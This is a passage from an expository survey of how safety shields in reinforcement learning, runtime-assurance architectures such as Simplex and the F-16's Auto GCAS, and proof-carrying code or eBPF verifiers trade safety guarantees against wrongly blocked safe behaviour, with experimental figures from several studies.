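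When some action carries no risk, v* is zero, and this rule blocks every action with any risk, for any δ above zero. In all the models that Heck and colleagues tested, the agent could avoid failure completely, so the delta-shield was as strict as the classical one. They therefore also tested an additive version, which allows any action whose risk exceeds v* by no more than a fixed amount.

An example from Heck and colleagues shows why neither version limits the total risk. An agent passes through three stages, and its total risk of failure must stay at or below 20%. In each of the first two stages, the agent can choose between a safe action and one that fails 10% of the time. The third stage has an unavoidable 10% risk. If the agent takes one risky action, its total risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, within the limit. A delta-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky action in the first stage because 19%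 is less than twice the unavoidable 10%. The shield keeps no record of the risk the agent has already taken, so it makes the same comparison in the second stage and allows the risky action again. The total risk is then 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

The paper that introduced the delta-shield acknowledges this problem. It considers assuming the worst about all later choices, but warns that this could leave the agent with no allowed action. TempestPy compares each action's risk separately with a fixed threshold, so at a threshold of 20% it would also let the agent take both risky actions in this example.

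### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield that tracks past risk can do better, but the impossibility result that Heck and colleagues published in May 2026 applies even to such shields. The proof uses a tiny model, which we can picture as two rooms. A coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right room. Each room has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in failure, and the total risk must not exceed 50%.

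A robot that plans to take the shortcut in only one of the two rooms meets the limit, because it enters each room half the time. A robot that plans to take the shortcut in whichever room it enters always fails.

Now suppose the robot is in the left room and proposes the shortcut. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with the first robot, whose plan was safe. If the shield allows it, it must block the shortcut in the right room to stop the third robot's unsafe plan. That block interferes with the second robot, whose plan was also safe. The shield therefore cannot stop every unsafe plan without interfering with a safe one.

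Heck and colleagues extended the proof to every risk limit strictly between 0% and 100%. The shortcuts don't have to be deadly either, since the same argument applies to a limit of 1% if each shortcut fails 2% of the time. This loss occurs because the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the other room. It differs from the losses caused by missing proofs or pessimistic models, since the shield here has the exact probabilities and unlimited computing time.

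A shield therefore has to assume something about the choices it can't observe. An optimistic shield assumes the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere else, so it never interferes with a safe policy but lets some unsafe ones through. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behavior everywhere else, so it keeps the total risk within the limit. In the experiments, however, it allowed hardly anything that the classical shield blocked.

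Between these two, Heck and colleagues define the saturated shield, which keeps every policy within the risk limit and can't allow any more policies without breaking it. Usually there are many such shields. In the two-room model, one allows the left shortcut and another allows the right one. Others allow both with limited probability, for example up to 30% for the left and up to 70% for the right. All of them are equally safe, so whoever builds the shield has to decide which safe behavior to give up.

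In practice, the builder can use a log of the agent's past choices to decide what the shield should allow. The method starts with the classical shield and goes through the log in order, adding a choice only if even the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would permit stays within the risk limit. The order matters because a useless choice early in the log can use up risk that a useful one would have needed. Given enough data, the result approaches a saturated shield.

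An online version needs no log. It starts as the classical shield and updates after each episode, so it blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating during an episode would break the guarantee. In the two-room model, for example, the shield would allow the left shortcut whenever the robot entered the left room and the right shortcut whenever it entered the right room, so the robot would always fail.

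### How many choices get through

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models. The corridor is a 5-by-3 grid with slippery floor and a pit. In the power-management model, a device tries to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. In the other two models, one with a smaller grid and one with a larger grid, a drone delivers goods and can collide with other drones. For each model they compared a greedy agent that ignored safety, a cautious one that had learned to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. The table gives the share of choices each shield allowed during the first 50 steps when the risk limit was 20%. The offline shield is the one built from a log.

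| Model and agent | Risk without shield | Classical shield allows | Safe offline shield allows | Additive delta-shield allows | Risk under delta-shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 12.5% | 2% | 97% | 74% | 12.5% |
| Corridor, random | 73.3% | 12% | 22% | 12% | 0% |
| Power management, greedy | 47.9% | 77% | 91% | 100% | 47.9% |
| Power management, cautious | 6.3% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 6.3% |
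| Smaller drone model, greedy | 24.0% | 21% | 66% | 100% | 24.0% |
| Smaller drone model, cautious | 1.4% | 55% | 86% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Larger drone model, greedy | 91.2% | 16% | 74% | 92% | 13.9% |

The greedy agent in the corridor already met the 20% limit, with a risk of only 12.5%, so an ideal gate would have blocked none of its choices. By that standard, every choice the classical shield blocked was a false rejection, and so were the 3% the offline shield blocked.

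Over 50 steps, 2% amounts to one allowed choice. This suggests that the agent took one step, the shield blocked its next move, and the agent kept proposing that same move until time ran out. An agent trained with the shield might have found another route. If so, the shield would have allowed far more of its choices.

The results also depend heavily on the risk limit. When Heck and colleagues lowered it from 20% to 10%, which is below the greedy agent's risk, the share that the offline shield allowed in the corridor fell from 97% to 20%. At 5%, the share was 2%, the same as under the classical shield.

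Caution helped much more in some models than in others. Even under the classical shield, the cautious agent kept 98% of its choices in the power-management model and 99% in the larger drone model. It kept only 55% in the smaller drone model and 2% in the corridor, where it did no better than the greedy agent.

The delta-shield was the most permissive in several rows, but in two of them it let the agent exceed the limit, once with a risk of 47.9%. In the larger drone model, it was both more permissive and less risky than the safe shield, allowing 92% of the greedy agent's choices at a risk of 13.9%. However, the delta-shield gives no guarantee, so nobody could have counted on this result in advance.

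The researchers built each offline shield from a million steps of the same agent they then tested, so its tolerated risk was already allotted to the actions that agent usually took. The shield would probably have blocked more of a different agent's actions, which would have lowered its high figures. The online shield, which learned as it ran, came close to those figures, with 94% in the corridor and 73% in the larger drone model.

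Shields also blocked more when they looked only at the current state and ignored how the agent got there. These simpler shields allowed 74% instead of 97% in the corridor and 24% instead of 66% in the smaller drone model. The full shields needed little computing power, as even the slowest handled about 700 choices per second and none needed more than 500 megabytes of memory.

### Asking the agent for its plan

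The two-room proof assumes that the shield observes only the agent's actions. A shield that also receives the agent's plan for using its permitted risk can avoid the problem. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a risk budget, which is the probability of failure it is still allowed. With each action, the agent must also output a budget for every possible next state. The shield allows the action if the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, is no larger than the current budget. No state's budget may be lower than the smallest probability of failure that the agent can achieve from that state.

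In the two-room model, the robot starts with a budget of 50%. Before the coin toss, it can request 100% in the left room and 0% in the right one. The average is 50%, so the shield accepts the request and later allows the left shortcut but not the right one. A robot with the opposite plan can request the opposite split. Taking both shortcuts would require an average of 100%, so the shield blocks that plan. The shield therefore allows exactly the safe plans. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the robot commits to a plan before chance decides which room it enters.

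Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, their shield is safe and lets the agent earn a reward arbitrarily close to that of the best safe policy, if the engineers compute the smallest achievable risks accurately enough. The shield therefore avoids the loss that Heck and colleagues had shown to be unavoidable for other shields. However, the agent has to be able to plan its risks, and if it divides its risk budget badly, the shield will still block actions that better planning would have allowed.

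Their main aim was to handle a different problem. Engineers rarely know the exact probabilities, so they estimate them from samples, compute an interval that contains the true value with high confidence, and have the shield assume the worst value in the interval. If an action has never failed in 10 trials, the standard formula they use still allows a failure probability of up to 31%, with 95% confidence for this single estimate. After 100 trials without failure the limit is 3.6%, and after 20,000 it is about 0.02%. The real intervals have to be wider still, because the shield needs all of them to be right at once.

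Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran tests on media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man. With few samples, their agents stayed well within the risk limit but earned less reward than they could have. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals around the estimated probabilities were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the rewards approached those of an agent whose shield had the true probabilities. Agents whose shield treated the estimates as exact often earned high rewards early on, but they frequently broke the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. Engineers can therefore recover useful behavior lost in this way by collecting more data, as long as they have a simulator or some other harmless way to try each action thousands of times.

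### What agents earn behind a shield

A shield can block 84% of an agent's choices without reducing its reward if the remaining choices include an equally good route. Heck and colleagues did not report rewards, so their table doesn't show how much reward the agents lost.

In studies that measured rewards, shielded agents often earned more than unshielded ones, at least during training. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in two grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava to reach a goal. The shielded agent earned high rewards early on, while the unshielded one took longer to do so and kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second, an opponent patrolled the grid. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent, and its rewards stayed low.

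The Pac-Man experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* had shown the same effect in 2018. The figures are averages over 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
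| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

An agent that was caught lost 500 points and the game ended, so one that the shield kept alive avoided the penalty and could eat more dots. The same researchers shielded a forklift in a simulated warehouse. When they shielded the eight crossings nearest the exit, its average score rose from −186 to 420, and the share of runs it completed from 16% to 71%.

In all these tasks, as in Safety Gymnasium, failures were unsafe and also hurt the agent's performance, so the results provide little evidence about tasks in which the risky action improves performance.

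Snake is closer to such a task because a player sometimes has to take risks to win. In the experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, two snakes compete to eat all the apples of their own color first, and a player can also win by cutting the other off. With a simple learner, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded agent won 54. But with a more advanced learner, a shield that blocked every move with a collision risk above 1% sometimes kept the snake away from its apples, so the opponent could finish first. This agent received slightly less reward in training than one whose shield intervened only at a risk of 50%, although both received more than an agent with no shield.

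Könighofer and colleagues also tested what the agents had learned. They used four methods to train a snake that was rewarded for risky attacks, and had each version play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. Two of the versions trained with an "informed" shield, which penalized the agent 100 points for every action it blocked.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
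| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield at 1% risk | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield at 1% risk | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield at 50% risk | 741 | 925 |

Without a shield, the agent that had trained with one won 172 fewer games than the agent that had trained without one. It had never experienced the crashes that blocked moves would have caused, so it had never learned to avoid those moves. The penalties made up for less than half of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suspect this is because the agent was penalized for moves that might lead to a crash some steps later, which makes the actual danger harder to recognize.

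With the shield on, each of the four versions won between 906 and 925 games, and differences of that size could be chance. So losing the exploration that the shield prevented barely hurt the agent's performance as long as the shield stayed in place. In the cruise-control experiment, by contrast, training with the shield made a large difference. The results probably differ because the snake trained without the shield lost 100 points for each lost game and had learned to avoid most collisions by itself, so the shield had less to correct.

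## Runtime assurance in aircraft, spacecraft and vehicles

Engineers can't list every state of an F-16 flying over mountains, so they can't compute a shield for it as they did for Pac-Man. Runtime assurance works without such a list, but it needs a backup controller that engineers trust and a reliable test of when the backup has to take over. A weak backup has to take over early, and a cautious test makes it take over even earlier, so these two parts largely determine how much useful behavior is lost.

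Engineers want runtime assurance because modern controllers are hard to verify. Hobbs and colleagues point out that designers of commercial aircraft must address any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Designers often can't prove anything rigorous about a large neural network. Runtime assurance lets them rely on proofs about a smaller, simpler part of the system instead.

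### The Simplex architecture

The classic design, Simplex, has four parts. An advanced controller performs the task. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to verify it. A simpler backup controller, which engineers have verified, keeps the machine safe. A monitor predicts where the advanced controller's next command would lead, and a switch sends the machine either that command or the backup's.

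Let x be the current state, A(x) the advanced controller's command, B(x) the backup's command, and f(x, u) the state that follows command u. Let R be a set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. The command u that reaches the machine is then

u = A(x) if f(x, A(x)) is in R, and u = B(x) otherwise.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) state nearly the same rule in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, except that their prediction can cover several time steps.

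The set R must contain no unsafe state, and the backup must keep the machine inside it, so if x is in R, then f(x, B(x)) is too. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) calls this a recoverable set and proves that the rule is safe. The machine starts in R. If the switch passes the advanced controller's command, the next state is in R because the monitor has just checked that. If it passes the backup's command, the next state is in R by the definition of R. The machine therefore never reaches an unsafe state. Since the proof assumes nothing about the advanced controller, engineers can update or replace it without redoing the proof.

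A popular shortcut is to simulate the advanced controller for a few seconds and switch to the backup only if the simulation ends in a collision. Miller and colleagues show that this can fail because a heavy vehicle takes time to respond, so by the time the simulation predicts a collision, the backup may no longer be able to prevent it. Simulating a longer period doesn't solve the problem in general, because the backup may have needed to take over even earlier.

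### How a poor backup costs performance

The recoverable set R contains only the states from which this particular backup keeps the system safe. It is usually smaller than Ω*, the largest set of states from which some way of acting does so. The backup's limits therefore rule out all safe behavior that enters states in Ω* but outside R.

Miller and colleagues give an extreme example with two safe states. The advanced controller would alternate between them forever without causing harm. The backup can hold the machine in the first state but would crash it from the second. R therefore contains only the first state, so the rule blocks every move to the second, and the advanced controller never acts even though all its actions would have been safe.

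A diving aircraft provides a numerical example of the same effect. The aircraft flies at a constant 200 meters per second with its wings level, and the backup pulls it out of the dive along a circular arc. If the backup pulls with n times the force of gravity, the arc's radius is roughly v²/((n − 1)g), where v is the speed and g is 9.81 meters per second squared. The height lost is the radius times (1 − cos θ), where θ is the dive angle.

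| Backup maneuver | Height lost in a 30° dive | Height lost in a 60° dive |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of 5 g | 137 m | 510 m |
| Pull of 3 g | 273 m | 1,019 m |
| Pull of 2 g | 546 m | 2,039 m |

A backup limited to 2 g has to take control at four times the height of one that pulls 5 g, so the pilot loses the airspace in between. For each second that the system switches earlier than necessary, the pilot loses another 100 meters of usable height in the 30° dive and 173 meters in the 60° dive.

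The table also shows that a fixed minimum altitude would have to be at least 510 meters to protect a pilot in a 60° dive, even with a 5 g system. The system would then interrupt every pilot who descends gently to 200 meters, although those pilots could still recover easily.

### Computing the safe region in advance or in flight

If engineers can write the recoverable set as a formula, as with the car that must be able to stop before a wall, they can use an explicit method, in which the monitor only has to evaluate the formula. In an implicit method, the monitor checks during operation whether the backup would still work by simulating it from the predicted next state. One of the monitors that Hamilton and colleagues tested is meant to keep a pendulum upright. It simulates the proposed command and then up to 100 steps of the backup, and it blocks the command if the pendulum tips too far at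 any point in the simulation.

Explicit methods take less computing time than implicit ones, but Hamilton and colleagues note that it is hard to define the safe set without making it too small. Implicit methods adapt to the situation, which matters for an aircraft flying through mountains, where the terrain ahead keeps changing. However, their simulation has to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a car at a standstill.

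Both methods still need a good backup controller, and in the original Simplex design engineers have to prove in advance that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues removed this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), where CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, or machines under computer control. Their backup can be a neural network or any other unverified program, because the monitor checks its plans one at a time.

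At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command. The backup controller then generates a plan that begins with this command and is meant to keep the machine safe indefinitely. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and runs its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and continues with the last plan it stored. The machine therefore always has a checked plan to follow, provided it started with one.

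This is a certificate gate for moving machines, in which the plan is the certificate, the backup controller is the prover, and the monitor is the checker. As with proof-carrying code, a faulty prover can cause refusals but not accidents. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the advanced controller stays in command throughout, so nothing is lost, if three conditions hold: every command it gives leaves some safe plan available, the backup finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. A backup that overlooks a safe plan causes a false rejection, just as a prover does when it fails to find a proof.

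In a simulation of the design, twelve robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All twelve robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

In the second test, groups of simulated F-16s flew toward the center of a circle from all sides. The backup used neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that was designed for encounters between two aircraft. With this system alone, two of three aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other. The usual limit for a near collision is 500 feet. With Black-Box Simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, no two aircraft came closer than 1,602 feet.

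With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the original system turned the aircraft so far off course that they stayed at least 5,342 feet apart. Under Black-Box Simplex, they flew much straighter routes and passed 1,600 feet apart, which left only 100 feet of margin. At the simulated speed of 807 feet per second, an aircraft covers that distance in about an eighth of a second, so the proof depends on the simulation being accurate.

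Slow safety checks can also reduce performance. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop. Checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft in turn would take that laptop about 16 seconds, but the system makes a new decision every two seconds. With one processor per aircraft, the check would take just over a second. A monitor that falls behind doesn't cause a collision, but the aircraft keep following an old plan, which at the start of the test meant flying in circles.

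### Sudden takeovers and small corrections

A Simplex switch passes the advanced controller's commands through unchanged until the last moment, then replaces them completely. An active set invariance filter instead makes, at each step, the smallest change to the advanced controller's command A(x) that satisfies a barrier constraint, a condition that keeps the machine from leaving the safe set.

A car that moves toward a wall at 3 meters per second and can brake at 1 meter per second squared needs 4.5 meters to stop. Its safety margin, h, is the distance to the wall minus this stopping distance. A common type of barrier constraint limits how fast h may shrink, for example to h meters per second. If the driver wants to accelerate at 1 meter per second squared, a filter that enforces this limit leaves the command unchanged as long as the wall is at least 10.5 meters away. At 7.5 meters it lets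 the driver hold the current speed but not increase it, and at 4.5 meters it applies the brakes fully.

A switch would have let the driver accelerate for much longer before braking hard. So the filter makes smaller changes but starts earlier, and which system is worse depends on the task. A passenger would probably prefer the filter, but a fighter pilot on a low attack run may prefer a system that does nothing until it is needed.

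### Time under the advanced controller

Miller and colleagues tried to use the backup controller as little of the time as possible. They trained the switch with reinforcement learning, giving it one point for every step under the advanced controller and a penalty for any safety violation.

The method is provable in principle because the penalty is so large. If γ is the discount factor, an agent that earns at most one point per step can collect at most 1/(1 − γ) points in total. The penalty is 1/(γⁿ(1 − γ)), where n is the number of states, so even a violation at the last possible moment outweighs everything the agent could have earned. The best policy therefore avoids violations whenever it can. In the experiments, the researchers replaced n with the episode length of 400 steps and set γ to 0.995, which gives a penalty of nearly 1,500 points.

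They compared the learned switch with one that uses reachability analysis to compute every state the vehicle might reach within a certain time, and switches controllers if any is unsafe. The table gives the average share of time the advanced controller was in control over 100 simulated runs per scenario. Neither switch caused a safety violation in these runs.

| Scenario | Reachability switch | Learned switch |
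|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Following a leader that drives in circles | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| The same with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 53.8% | 46.8% |

The learned switch more than tripled the share in cruise control and nearly doubled it for the single aircraft. In two scenarios it did worse, because training found a safe policy but not the best one.

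These gains come without a proof, because the theorem covers only the best possible policy and nobody can confirm that a trained neural network has found it. By the 95% standard used for the shields above, 100 runs without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 3.6%. Most of the reachability results aren't proved either, because the researchers could compute a recoverable set only for cruise control and elsewhere used the shortcut that can switch too late. The learned switch also depends on how one advanced controller behaves, so engineers would have to retrain it after every update to that controller, losing one of the main advantages of Simplex.

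Time under the advanced controller can also be a misleading measure. Miller and colleagues trained a second set of switches that were rewarded for keeping the follower in a zone behind the leader, whichever controller was in charge. In cruise control, the new switch used the advanced controller only 5.6% of the time, yet the car followed slightly more closely than under the switch that used it 65.3% of the time, at an average distance of 11.6 instead of 12.3. With the single aircraft, the advanced controller's share of the time fell from 89.0% to 59.5%, and the distance hardly changed. The advanced controller in the cruise-control test was crude, always applying full acceleration or full braking, so the car lost little when the backup controller took over.

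In 2020, Cofer and colleagues applied runtime assurance to a neural network that taxis an aircraft. In 2022, they reported a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with the same kind of protection.

### Agents that come to rely on the filter

A controller trained with a safety filter may learn to rely on the filter for safety. Hamilton and colleagues investigated this with 880 trained agents. They combined two learning algorithms with four types of runtime assurance: switches and minimal-change filters, each in an explicit and an implicit version. They trained every combination with ten random seeds because the result of a single run can be misleading by chance.

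Hamilton and colleagues took this care because, when they tried to reproduce earlier studies from the original code, they found that the comparisons often favored the safe method. Some gave the filtered agents easier starting positions, some made the unfiltered agents learn how to continue after a crash, and some tuned the settings only for the filtered agents. Once they removed these differences, almost all the improvements disappeared. This is a reason to be cautious about any experiment in which a filtered agent beats an unfiltered one by a wide margin.

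The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a small spacecraft with a larger one in two or three dimensions. The table shows the share of successful attempts for agents trained using PPO, one of the two algorithms, with an implicit switch in place. Some of these agents lost points whenever the switch intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with switch | Success without switch |
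|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, the agents trained without a penalty succeeded in 92% of attempts with the switch and 34% without it. Whether an agent became dependent on the switch varied with the random seed, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries this risk. Penalties made dependence less likely, as in the three-dimensional task, but didn't eliminate it. Könighofer and colleagues found a similar pattern in Snake, where agents trained with a shield won fewer games after it was removed.

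The agents that did best overall had trained without a filter but with a penalty for safety violations. Among the four types of runtime assurance, the explicit switch worked best. The researchers think this is because a switch intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the agent explore more than a filter that keeps correcting it. But they ranked the methods by how the agents performed with the protection off. If the protection always stays on, an agent's dependence on it matters less, and the ranking could be different.

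In the docking task, the safety rule is also slightly looser than the goal requires. The switch enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer. At 20 meters, where the docking zone begins, the limit is 0.24 meters per second, but any speed above 0.2 meters per second there counts as a crash, so an agent can stay within the limit throughout its approach and still crash.

### The F-16's ground collision system

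In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues' account of the incident.

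Auto GCAS is runtime assurance with a human as the advanced controller. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system continually predicts the path of a recovery maneuver and compares it with a profile of the highest ground ahead. It takes over the instant the predicted path touches that profile (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*). It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and hands control back to the pilot.

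Between 1992 and 2004, Air Force pilots flew 34 F-16s into the ground, and 24 people died. The Air Force had first tried to prevent such crashes with warnings, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, six different warning systems did not change the accident rate per flight hour. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. The systems also often warned too early, and annoyed pilots ignored the warnings or switched the systems off. False alarms therefore reduce safety when users can switch a safety system off.

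The developers therefore made "nuisance free" a requirement. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, lists "do not interfere" before "prevent collisions" in its design requirements. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without the system taking over.

Test pilots flew toward the ground at many angles to find out how much room this left, and they did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team then designed the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for a human but enough for the computer. Almost everything the system prevents is therefore something no pilot wants to do, so very little useful behavior is lost. This works only because the backup maneuver is so strong. A recovery at 2 g would have to begin at a height where pilots fly on purpose.

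After the first demonstrations in 2010, the developers changed the predictions, the recovery maneuver and the altitude buffers, both to protect pilots in more situations and to reduce needless activations. Pilots resisted the system at first, but a member of the test community told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, in *Automation saves another pilot*, that pilots had completely reversed their opinion within weeks of its introduction in 2014.

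The F-22 has a simpler version that uses a preset altitude instead of scanning the terrain. It has the same weakness as the fixed floor in the dive example, but it still performs the recovery maneuver automatically.

### What engineers have proved about it and what they have tested

The logic of Auto GCAS follows the Simplex rule, so the same safety argument applies. If the map is correct, the aircraft's position is accurate, the recovery follows the predicted path, and the pilot doesn't interfere, the aircraft will clear the ground. The evidence that these conditions hold comes from testing, including more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in the 2010 demonstration project. Even if all of them succeeded, that would show only that fewer than about one recovery in 500 fails, at the same 95% standard as before.

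Automatic ground collision systems are difficult to test. A U.S. Navy program manager said in Defense Daily's *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System* that installing one would be easy but testing it could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground".

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal crashes of this type. The pilot can cancel a recovery at any time or turn the system off. The designers accepted the small remaining risk so that the system would not interfere with the pilot.

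Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count for the F-16, crediting the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Fabara reported in 2012 that planners expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life, so it has already saved more lives than forecast.

The Air Force Safety Center credits the F-22's system with three saves, while Lockheed Martin credits it with one, according to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022). EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* describes one debatable case. Over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the system only sounded a warning, and the disoriented pilot recovered the aircraft without further help. The Safety Center counted this as a save because the pilot would probably have gone below the minimum altitude or hit the water otherwise. All these figures measure benefits. The evidence that needless recoveries are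 rare is less direct and consists mainly of the test results and the pilots' change of mind.

The Navy took longer to adopt such a system. In 2025, its Super Hornets and Growlers still had a system that only warned the pilot, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the Navy has since decided to put Auto GCAS on both.

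### When the obstacle moves

Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground, which is fixed and mapped. The Air Force Research Laboratory built a second system to prevent midair collisions, which can choose among nine maneuvers because a simple pull-up could itself cause a collision. The two aircraft exchange data and coordinate their maneuvers. The laboratory has combined this system with Auto GCAS and flown the combination successfully, but said it could not put it into service because the aircraft lacked a suitable fast, encrypted data link. The Air Force had been losing an average of about one F-16 a year in midair collisions.

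Civil aviation has adopted a backup that acts only in emergencies. Garmin Autoland, which lands an aircraft by itself, is installed on more than 2,500 aircraft. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports a single recorded activation outside of testing, which succeeded. Because it acts so rarely, the system hardly limits what pilots can do, but one landing is very little evidence of its reliability.

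Cars and drones don't have a complete map of obstacles or a data link to every pedestrian, so their monitors have to rely on cameras and other sensors, and often on neural networks to interpret the data. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles that use large AI models, with a verified safe controller as the backup. They want the object recognizer to report how certain it is, and to output "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold. To keep a guarantee, the monitor would have to treat an unknown object as a possible obstacle, so the car would also brake for plastic bags it could safely drive over.

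## Proof-carrying code and the safe programs that checkers reject

Runtime assurance checks a machine's commands one at a time while it moves, whereas proof-carrying code checks a whole program once, before it starts, and then lets it run without supervision. If that check wrongly rejects a safe program, the user can't run any of it. Most of the evidence on this loss comes from the Linux kernel, which accepts certain outside programs only after an automatic check has shown them to be safe.

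### A proof attached to the program

The kernel of an operating system has access to the whole machine, so a faulty program inside it can crash or corrupt everything. But some programs run much faster there, such as packet filters, which pick out the network packets an application should receive. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed proof-carrying code for such programs, in which the supplier attaches a proof that the program is safe and the kernel only has to check that proof.

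The kernel first publishes a safety policy. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel gives a program the address of a table entry with two words of memory, a tag and a data word. The program may read both words but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes to the data word. The kernel works through the instructions from last to first and computes the statement that must be true for the program to be safe, which is "the tag is readable, and if the tag is not zero, the data word is writable." The policy guarantees exactly this, so the proof is short. If the programmer leaves out the test, the statement becomes "the tag is readable and the data word is writable," which doesn't follow from the policy, so no proof exists.

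The kernel computes the statement to be proved from the code it received, so tampering with the code or the proof cannot get an unsafe program accepted. The kernel rejects the altered program unless the proof still establishes that statement, in which case the program is safe.

Necula and Lee wrote several packet filters by hand in assembly language and generated the safety proofs automatically. The kernel checked each proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran without added safety checks and were faster than filters made safe by other methods. But they contained no loops, and Necula and Lee considered the difficulty of automating proofs one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

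### Why finding a proof is harder than checking it

A loop shows the difference. Suppose a program reads a list of 100 items, whose valid positions are 0 to 99. It tracks its position p, which starts at 0, and the number n of items left, which starts at 100. In each pass it reads item p, adds 1 to p and subtracts 1 from n. It stops when n is 0.

To prove that the program never reads past the end, the prover needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. One that works is "p + n = 100, and neither number is negative". The checker confirms that the invariant is true at the beginning, since 0 + 100 = 100, and that each pass preserves it, since adding 1 to p and subtracting 1 from n leaves the sum unchanged. It also confirms that the invariant rules out reading past the end, since n is at least 1 during a pass, so p is at most 99.

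These tasks take no longer for a list of a billion items. The prover, however, has to find a statement that adds p and n among the unlimited number it could try. By Rice's theorem, no search method can succeed for every safe program.

### A kernel that does both jobs

Linux lets users add eBPF programs to the kernel, mostly for networking, monitoring and security. Before accepting a program, the kernel's verifier must establish that the program uses memory safely and eventually stops. The program comes without a proof, so the verifier has to find one itself, within strict limits on time and memory. Fink (2026) points out in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* that this design has an advantage, because the kernel doesn't have to trust a compiler or any other outside tool. But the verifier has to reject a program whenever it can't establish a fact it needs.

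To save time, the verifier approximates. For each value, it stores the smallest and largest possible number and tracks which bits are certain to be 0 or 1. *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, by Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, gives an example of the lost precision. A program takes a number from 142 to 145 and another from 13 to 15 and keeps only the bits that are 1 in both. The result can be 0, 1, 12, 13, 14 or 15. The narrowest range that covers these results is 0 to 15, which includes ten numbers that never occur. Tracking single bits doesn't exclude them either, because each of the last four bits can be 0 or 1. If any of those ten numbers would be unsafe, the verifier rejects the program even if it is safe.

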